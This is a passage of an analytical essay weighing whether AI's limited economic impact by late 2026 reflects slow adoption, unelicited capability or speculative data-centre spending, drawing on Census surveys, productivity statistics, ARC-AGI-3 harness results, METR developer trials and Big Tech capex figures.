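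The J-curve could explain weak productivity figures during an AI boom, but only if firms are making these hidden investments on a large scale. At the end of 2025 most were not. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a US Census Bureau survey in which 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it. About 15% had trained staff, another 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Large firms may be investing much more than these averages suggest. But the typical firm had not begun the reorganisation that would cause a dip, and a simpler explanation for the weak figures is that it was barely using AI.

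### How fast firms are adopting AI

Estimates of adoption vary so widely that both sides can find one they like. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the Census survey in detail, and Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared it for the Federal Reserve with surveys of workers and of executives. These are the main results from the winter of 2025–26:

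| What the survey counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in any business function | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighting each firm by its number of employees | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers who used generative AI at work | 41% | Allen |
| US workers who used it daily in the previous week | 12% | Allen |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | Allen |
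| Firms using AI in four countries, according to executives | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Firm size accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%, although Allen thinks it probably explains much of it. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the largest 0.9% employ more than half of the workforce and are the most likely to use AI. But weighting the Census results by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%. Allen also suggested that people answering the Census may count only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say they are using AI.

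The Census figures for AI use have risen quickly since. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of all US firms using AI rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Results from before November 2025 are not comparable because the bureau asked a narrower question until then. Later results may not be comparable either, because on 19 October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to start asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI".

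If the share of American firms using AI kept rising at the same rate, it would reach half around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took nearly forty years to supply half of factory power. This comparison overstates how much faster AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI at all in the last two weeks, whereas the figures for motors measured installed machinery.

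Narayanan and Kapoor object to claims of rapid AI adoption because "deployment is not diffusion," as they wrote in the guide. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They criticised a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix charged a subscription from the start, so both would be expected to grow more slowly. ChatGPT also seems to have taken another year to reach 200 million. In one survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but the survey counted software that transcribes dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

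Opponents of this explanation can argue that AI use has become both broader and deeper since then. ChatGPT passed a billion users in July 2026. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew from 5 million weekly users at the end of May to about 8 million in mid-July, and more than a million people were using it for work other than software development, according to The Next Web (2026). Still, use in most offices was light when the surveys were taken. Even the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and 57% of the firms using AI in the Census survey used it in three or fewer business functions.

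I think Narayanan and Kapoor were right about what the early user counts showed, but the Census trend does little to support their separate claim that adoption is slow by historical standards.

### Productivity and white-collar jobs in 2026

American productivity growth has picked up. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to revised estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

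It is too early to say that the upswing of the J-curve has begun, though someone who believes in the J-curve might see it here. The average since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT and is close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Quarterly figures also vary a lot, and the bureau's first estimate for this quarter was 3.6%. Over the year, output rose 2.6% while hours worked rose only 0.2%, which could mean that AI did some of the extra work or just that employers were reluctant to hire.

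In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–19 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

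They cautioned that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since the decline began in the spring of 2023, and that September only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI to produce goods or services. AI can hardly have caused much of the early decline, although it may well have caused more of the later decline.

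The firms report almost no effect on employment. In the survey Tabarrok described, 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. Weighting by employment barely changed the result. This is hard to reconcile with AI having removed 1.5 million jobs, unless managers don't think of leaving a post empty as an effect of AI, and some probably don't.

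Evidence about young people is more suggestive. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But the end of the pandemic boom would also have hurt these graduates more than others if technology companies would normally have hired many of them.

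Together, the figures suggest that AI's effects on the whole economy are still small but may no longer be zero, so there is somewhat less for slow adoption to explain than there was a year ago.

### Why the same delay counts differently for each view

Slow diffusion is part of the core claim of the normal-technology view. If AI spread through the economy and transformed it within five years, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. For the fast-change view, slow diffusion is an auxiliary assumption, which *AI 2027* makes for the years before AI research takes off. If ordinary firms adopted AI sooner than that scenario assumed, proponents of the fast-change view could drop the assumption, and their core claim would be better supported.

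The quiet economy supports the normal-technology view but doesn't refute the fast-change view. The strength of that support depends on how likely a quiet economy was under the rival view. If, hypothetically, the probability of a quiet 2026 was 0.95 under the normal-technology view and 0.8 under *AI 2027*, the Bayes factor in favour of the normal-technology view would be about 1.2, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Against a forecaster who expected a boom and put the probability of a quiet year at only 0.1, it would be 9.5. People often cite the 2026 economy as evidence against fast change in general, when it counts mainly against forecasts of a boom that year.

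People who expect fast change can't explain every missing effect by slow adoption, however. The leading AI company in *AI 2027* can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or insurers to reorganise. If those models did not speed up its research, slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not explain why.

### Would an AI that works like a person spread faster?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected human-level AI within a decade or two, yet he made some of the sharpest criticisms of the diffusion argument. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called the argument "cope", meaning a comforting rationalisation, for the models' lack of ability.

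Patel reasoned that because companies hire new people all the time, they would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do what knowledge workers do. He borrowed a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who noted that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy at once and that an AI with general human abilities could do the same. Patel thought hiring such an AI would be even easier than hiring a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and copying a proven AI would avoid the risk of choosing a bad applicant.

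On this account, the models lacked the ability to learn on the job. Patel described a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a type of cell called a macrophage. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because no laboratory would pay for a separate training run for each such small task, while a human assistant learns them while working.

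Patel was very confident that real ability would soon show in the economy, so it was consistent with Strevens's formula to attribute the lack of economic effects to the models' limitations.

Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in the guide some months earlier that many of the barriers to adoption lie outside the AI, which could serve as a reply to Patel. An AI that has read every file in a hospital still has no medical licence, and nobody can sue it for malpractice. The comparison with immigrants also supports Patel less than it seems to, because a surgeon who moves to another country may spend years requalifying for reasons that have nothing to do with skill.

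A second reply is that immigrants usually take jobs that already exist, and putting AI into existing jobs one at a time is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else. The largest gains might still have to wait for a new kind of firm. I don't find this fully convincing, because cheap replacements for office workers would be enough to transform the economy, even if firms weren't redesigned. Much office work also needs no licence. If AI could do it as well as a competent employee, with no more supervision, Patel seems right that decades of delay would be hard to explain.

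But the AI systems that firms were buying in 2025 were unreliable and could not learn a job as a new employee would, which is partly why firms had to rearrange work around them. For those systems, "missing abilities" and "slow diffusion" describe much the same problem. The disagreement is about whether the delay will shrink as the models improve. Patel's argument implies that it should shrink quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect barriers outside the models to preserve most of it.

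There is little evidence so far on whether better capabilities speed up adoption. The Next Web reported that use of OpenAI's agent tools rose about 2.5 times in the week after the company released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. That looks like a response to better capabilities, but OpenAI also launched a new product around the same time, and Altman had repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage people to use the tools. The Census figures for large firms rose steadily through the year.

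### What would count against slow adoption

The slow-adoption explanation does well on two of the four tests for explaining away a surprise. Both camps stated it in advance, and anyone can check it by asking firms how they use AI. It does less well on the other two tests, which concern new predictions and limits.

The first results fit the prediction that reorganised firms will outperform similar ones. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly performed better, and that employment tended to fall at firms that had deployed AI in their business functions and invested in their operations. After accounting for that deployment and investment, they found that workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not associated with a fall in employment. One would expect this pattern if the effects come from reorganisation rather than from giving workers chatbots.

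However, Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so their success may have come before they adopted it. A better test would pair firms with similar records, where one firm in each pair then reorganises, and compare them for several years. If the reorganised firms were doing no better after five years, slow adoption would no longer be a reasonable explanation, and shortcomings in the AI itself would be a more likely one.

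New firms offer a quicker test. A firm that starts in 2026 has no old procedures to undo, just as a new factory in 1910 had no steam engine to write off. If the need to reorganise is holding AI back, firms built around AI from the start should show large gains early, at least in industries without heavy regulation. If they struggle as much as their older competitors, the models probably can't do the work.

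A prediction that effects will take "decades" is hard to test because it covers such a wide range of dates. If AI follows the pattern of electricity, the wait could last until the 2060s, while the pattern of personal computers suggests an upturn in the late 2030s. If American productivity grew by 5% a year for several years before 2035, that would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view. There would be similarly strong evidence against the fast-change view if AI companies automated their own research and the economy still looked ordinary ten years later. Neither camp should extend its deadline by citing a barrier it had not mentioned before.

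Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues around the end of 2025 expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. That is too small to detect in national statistics, where a single revision can change a quarter's growth rate by more than a percentage point. To check the forecasts, researchers would have to survey the same firms again at the end of 2028.

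Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI, though nobody yet knows whether they can predict what it will do for them. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' expectations with their actual use six months later. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

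## Untapped capability as the reason results disappoint

Patel inferred from AI's missing economic effects that the models lacked ability. Others explain disappointing results by saying that the model could have done the work if someone had prompted it in the right way and given it what the task required. People who expect fast change rely on this explanation the most.

Many poor results still need explaining. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models late in 2026 on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Yet one of the six, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had recently scored 100% on a difficult reasoning test.

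### What a test score measures

Training leaves a model with a fixed set of numbers, called weights, but how well the model does on a task also depends on how it is set up. A clearer prompt, a web browser, some further training, or more time to reason before answering can improve its results. The program that connects a model to its task, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can see.

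Results also depend on the user's skill. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He thought it was highly useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence, though most of the feedback he saw was negative.

A score therefore measures how well a model does when used in one way. If the model fails, another way might have worked, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

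A "capability overhang" is the gap between what a model can do and what people have got it to do. Writers on AI safety use the term for skills that nobody has yet found in a model, which worry them because someone could find a dangerous one after release. OpenAI has also used it for the gap between what its models can do and what most customers ask them to do. This second sense overlaps with slow diffusion, since both happen when customers take years to learn a tool.

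### How much elicitation has added

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the gap. They collected techniques that other researchers had applied to already trained models and converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

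In one example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped as much as multiplying the training computation by more than 20, and it took about 0.1% of the computation used in the original training. Encouraging a model to think step by step was equivalent to a more than 9-fold increase in training computation on many tests, but each answer took about ten times as much computation. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training computation.

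These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate, and researchers tend to publish the techniques that worked. The gains were also often narrow, as with a calculator, which does not make a model better at law. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because AI companies have built several of these techniques into their products, so today's models already have much of the gain.

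More computation per answer can also raise a score, sometimes at great expense. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. That cut the failures by about half, but someone who had seen only the cheaper run would still have had a roughly accurate view of the model's ability.

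### Two settings and a puzzle test

A much larger gap appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from ARC Prize, the foundation behind these puzzles. The model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although it had solved open problems in mathematics.

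OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

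OpenAI thought of this explanation only after a bad score, but the explanation was easy to test, and the test supported it. The episode should also make people more careful about diagnosing a model from its failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had studied recordings of two earlier models and said the games test, among other things, whether a model transfers what it learned on one level to the next. Sol was trying to do that while losing its reasoning after each move.

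ARC Prize told The Decoder that it runs every model without company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, the foundation tested it with and without such settings, and promised in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* to report both kinds of score from then on. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra's November score as 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the foundation's figure for the same model on the standard set-up as 70.3%.

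| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the company's models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

Better elicitation explains only part of the progress here. Letting Sol keep its reasoning raised its score to 38.3%, but GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, solved nearly everything with the same kind of help. The comparison is imperfect because Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, but those games seem harder, since Sol did worse on them in the standard set-up. Astra did much better than Sol in both set-ups.

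The harness also changes what people would conclude about how the model works. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting to 17.5% at the low one, which suggests that it needs extensive reasoning for every game. In the adapted harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. The best adapted run also cost less than the best standard one, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a tester cannot assume that an expensive test has shown everything a model can do.

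The fairer set-up depends on the question. ARC Prize believes that a future human-level AI should manage with the standard harness, deciding for itself which notes to keep. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapted harness is closer to how they played.

### The METR trial

Workplace trials are harder to interpret, because the results also depend on the user. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known one. Between February and June 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source software projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large ones into pieces of an hour or two. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

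The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterward, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

METR's own researchers found the slowdown confusing because they had recently published evidence that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two. They worried that readers would conclude that AI tools were not capable or useful in general (METR, 2025). They offered three ways to reconcile the results. The trial might have understated what AI could do, for example because the developers knew their large code bases so well that AI had little to add. Benchmarks and personal accounts might have overstated what AI could do. Or the trial, the benchmarks and the personal accounts might each have been accurate for different kinds of work.

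All three views of AI's future can accommodate the trial. On the deflationary view, it showed that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities and that users overestimate how much the models help them. On the normal-technology view, it illustrated how little a benchmark reveals about skilled work in a real organisation. People who expect fast change could blame the tools of early 2025, or developers who had not yet learned to use them.

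One participant combined the last two explanations in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The participant could believe that AI had been a hindrance a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of newer models, which needed far less guidance. The post also revealed a flaw in the study's design, which had let the participant withhold some important or daunting tasks, for fear of having to do them without AI, and some large open-ended ones, where AI might have saved more time.

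METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

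Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speed-up. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the problem of withheld tasks had become much worse. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long they spent on each task.

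METR concluded that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. Some people nevertheless presented the result as an 18% productivity gain, which *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rightly criticised. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

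The most successful explanation for the original slowdown was that it was temporary, but the follow-up does little to show whether elicitation was the reason. Between the two trials the models improved and the developers got more practice, and either could have produced the change. To separate the two effects, METR would have had to give practised developers the old models. If they had worked faster with those, the old models would already have had the ability during the first trial.

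The idea that AI fails to help experts on large, familiar code bases fits the data slightly less well. If it were right, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, because they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They seem to have gained less, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

A developer who refuses to work without AI may be saving a great deal of time, or may only feel faster, as the first group did while working more slowly. The same doubt applies to a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026. The median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR gave reasons to be sceptical of numbers that large. People also take on different tasks once they have AI. If someone builds a tool in one hour that would once have taken ten, but the tool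 was never worth ten hours of work, they have not become ten times as productive.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that avoids some of these problems. Everyone in the pilot had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so there was less reason to refuse. Random assignment also means that differences in skill should not favour either model. The pilot covered only one task, but it suggests that users are limited partly by the model they have, and that practice alone would not remove this limit.

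### Setting a limit on the excuse

A model's success is stronger evidence about its capability than its failure, because a model that solves a problem by itself, without having seen the answer, can solve that problem. When a model fails, someone can always suggest another prompt, so there needs to be a limit on explaining failures as untapped capability.

A test reports a model's score with one elicitation method, while "capability" usually means something like the highest score that any method could produce. With no restriction on methods, this maximum is close to meaningless, because even a program that typed at random would eventually prove any provable theorem, given a perfect checker and unlimited time. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. If a computer can check the answers, this ability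 is useful and the amount of computing it needs is known, but it is useless if an engineer has to read all 3,000.

So a claim about capability should include a budget B, and it then means the highest score any method can reach within B.

Failures can also add up, even though none is conclusive. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a competent attempt would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. After three independent failures, the probability that the model has it drops from 50% to about 6%. This calculation depends on the failures being independent. A thousand more runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness would have added very little, because the harness would have discarded the model's reasoning in every one.

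The simplest way to set a limit is to fix the budget in advance. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had access for ten business days and tested the model on five tasks. A failure in such a test supports the modest claim that a skilled outside team could not get the model to do something in two weeks, which is specific enough for a later team to refute. The test is weaker evidence of what millions of users will find in the following year. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which companies take precautions before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level, because someone will probably improve on the measurement.

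Another way is to let experts try, ideally people who know the model well and want it to succeed. Developers usually know their own models best, as OpenAI showed with Sol, but they are also tempted to keep trying until they get a flattering number. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing" in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In tests of dangerous abilities, developers may instead be tempted to settle for a low score, since it makes a model easier to release.

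The most informative check is to retest old models with new methods. If elicitation was the problem, the score should rise while the weights stay the same. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. TNW reported that Nvidia later built a harness that let the model complete every level, and Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, announced a score of 99.95% with its own harness. If these results hold up on games the engineers had never seen, the official result missed more than two thirds of the possible score for reasons outside the model. If the engineers tuned the harness to games they knew, some of the gain came from their knowledge of those games.

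Researchers could make such retests routine and record how much each model's scores had risen a year after its release. The record would show how large a shortfall poor elicitation usually explains. If old models typically gained ten points, anyone who blamed elicitation for a 50-point shortfall would need to identify an unusual cause, such as a harness that deleted the model's reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol, the two Astra models, Argon and Opus 5 gained between 25 and 70 points from a change of harness, but that benchmark is famous partly because its gaps were so large, so it shouldn't be treated as typical.

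### When the helper does the work

Sceptics can reasonably reply that a capability that appears only with a lot of expert help may belong to the expert. TNW made a version of this argument about GPT-6 Astra, pointing out that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. In a further experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. ARC Prize said that people should credit the results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said that nobody yet knew how robust its abilities were.

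The reply is weaker when the improvement comes from a change of settings than when it comes from a person's coaching. OpenAI's adapter lets the model keep its own thoughts, using features open to any developer, and contains no information about the games. A person who watched each game and gave hints would be contributing part of the solution, and people have to ask whether Alpöge's guidance to Claude on the Riemann hypothesis did the same.

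Swapping the model while keeping the help the same gives a rough measure of how much each contributes. If a weak model does nearly as well as a strong one with the same harness, the harness accounts for most of the result. Sol and Astra had similar help on ARC-AGI-3 and finished about 60 points apart, so the help alone cannot explain Astra's result. METR's pilot used the same logic with human partners.

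At work, it also matters how often the AI needs expert help. A firm can pay an expert once to build a good harness and then use it for thousands of tasks. If the expert has to rewrite the instructions or check the output each time, much of the saving disappears. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports signs of this in data from 718 companies. AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but colleagues spent longer reviewing it and sent more of it back, so the amount of finished software rose by less.

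Working out what a colleague wants from a vague request is an ability employers expect of employees. A model that needs an expert to spell out every request lacks that ability, however well it does once the request is clear. The poor results at Epoch could mean that the models lack it, or only that they needed better setup. Epoch could find out by giving an expert a week to set up the same six models, then testing them on a new batch of tasks without the expert's help.

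## Data-centre spending as informed expectation or as a bubble

The companies building data centres are spending money much faster than AI brings it in. People who expect fast change infer that these companies can see large returns coming, while people who hold the deflationary view infer that investors are too optimistic.

### What the companies spend and earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. In 2022 they spent about $150 billion, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026).

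Three of the four spent more cash in that quarter than their businesses produced. The table combines Fitzgerald's planned capex figures with results that 王 (2026) reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after paying for capex.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Growth in a year |
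|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | – | – |

Cloud revenue is only a rough guide to AI revenue, because it includes ordinary storage and computing. Meta earns its return on AI mainly by selling more effective advertising. Alphabet's cash flow would have been negative even without the $5.2 billion fine it paid to the European Union that quarter.

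The companies are borrowing to cover the difference. By mid-August, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025 (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). They have also committed to future spending. As of March, for example, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun. But its customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business by the end of September. S&P Global expects six large AI builders to have negative cash flow this year and next, and to recover only around 2029.

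### Spending as a sign of what insiders know

The executives who approve data-centre budgets can see things that outsiders can't, such as unreleased models, order books and how heavily customers use what they have bought. They are also risking their companies' money, which makes their spending more credible than a speech. The argument is that nobody would risk this much without expecting a large return, and that only a transformative technology could provide one.

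Wachter and Wachter turned this reasoning into a model, assuming that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. They calculated that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the roughly $1.09 trillion they estimate five firms will invest in 2027. By their calculation, that would add about 5 percentage points to US economic growth in total by 2030.

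Five points is a lot compared with the 0.7 or so that the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add to productivity over ten years. But it comes to little more than one point a year, which is comparable to what computers added to American productivity growth in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter also describe scenarios in which AI adds as much as 58 points by 2030. These assume that further leaps of the same size may follow, with odds chosen to match the range of industry forecasts. So even someone who fully accepts that companies invest rationally can infer only the modest scenario from the planned spending, because the explosive ones depend on the industry's own forecasts.

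The last step of the argument is also weak. Meta can make money from AI that is slightly better at choosing advertisements, and a cloud company can make money from paying customers whatever they use the computing for.

### The break-even probability

A large outlay does not even show that the company thinks it will probably succeed. Suppose a project costs 100, returns 1,000 if it succeeds and 30 if it fails. Let p be the probability of success. The company breaks even on average when

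1,000p + 30(1 − p) = 100

which gives p = 70/970, or about 7%. A company that was 10% confident and a company that was 90% confident would both go ahead. In general, the break-even probability is the cost minus the payoff from failure, divided by the difference between the two payoffs. It moves a lot when the payoffs change:

| Return on success | Return on failure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
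| 1,000 | 80 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 300 | 30 | 26% |
| 150 | 30 | 58% |

The larger the possible return, the less confident companies need to be to justify the spending. The spending is therefore weaker evidence of confidence for people who expect fast change, because they think the possible return is enormous. It is strongest for someone who thinks AI will return perhaps one and a half times its cost, since companies would then have to believe they will probably get that return. Still, if executives think there is a 7% chance of a tenfold return, they take that possibility more seriously than many holders of the deflationary view do.

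### Other reasons to spend

A company that fears its rivals needs even less optimism about AI to justify spending. Suppose that staying out would cost the company 500 if AI succeeded, because competitors would take its customers. The break-even probability then falls from 7% to about 5% in the main example, and from 26% to 9% in the example with a return of 300. Executives have described their decisions in these terms. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of investing too much.

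A company may also spend to keep an option open. If it can put in 20 first, find out whether the technology works, and put in the other 80 only if it does, then the project is worth starting at a probability of less than 2% (assuming the first 20 loses the same share of its value on failure as the whole 100 would). This describes the early years of the boom better than 2026, because leases like Microsoft's commit a company before it knows whether the technology works.

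Cheap finance shifts risk to lenders. Suppose the company sets up a separate business for the project, puts in 20 and borrows 80 at 10% interest. If the project fails, the lenders take the 30 that is left. If it succeeds, the company repays 88 and keeps 912, so it needs only about a 2% chance of success to break even on its 20. This example fits smaller data-centre firms better than Amazon and Alphabet, which mostly borrow on their own credit and would have to repay whatever happened. Borrowing has also become more expensive. The US government was paying 5.08% on ten-year bonds on 2 December (Xinhua 2026, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*).

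Some suppliers also fund their own customers. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, and the start-up spends it on that company's computing services, the cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon and Alphabet both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on large orders from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such arrangements can be sensible, and the start-ups do have paying users, but orders from a company that depends on its suppliers' money are weaker evidence of demand than orders from a bank or a hospital.

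Finally, executives copy each other. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that failing conventionally does less harm to a reputation than succeeding unconventionally, and an executive who overspends alongside every competitor has a ready excuse. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their spending plans between January and July 2026. If each was watching the other two, the three increases may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones.

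None of these motives rules out real confidence, and an executive could easily have several at once. But they make the spending likely whether or not insiders expect a transformation. If the probability of spending on this scale were 0.9 when insiders expect one and 0.6 when they don't, the Bayes factor would be only 1.5.

### The case for a bubble

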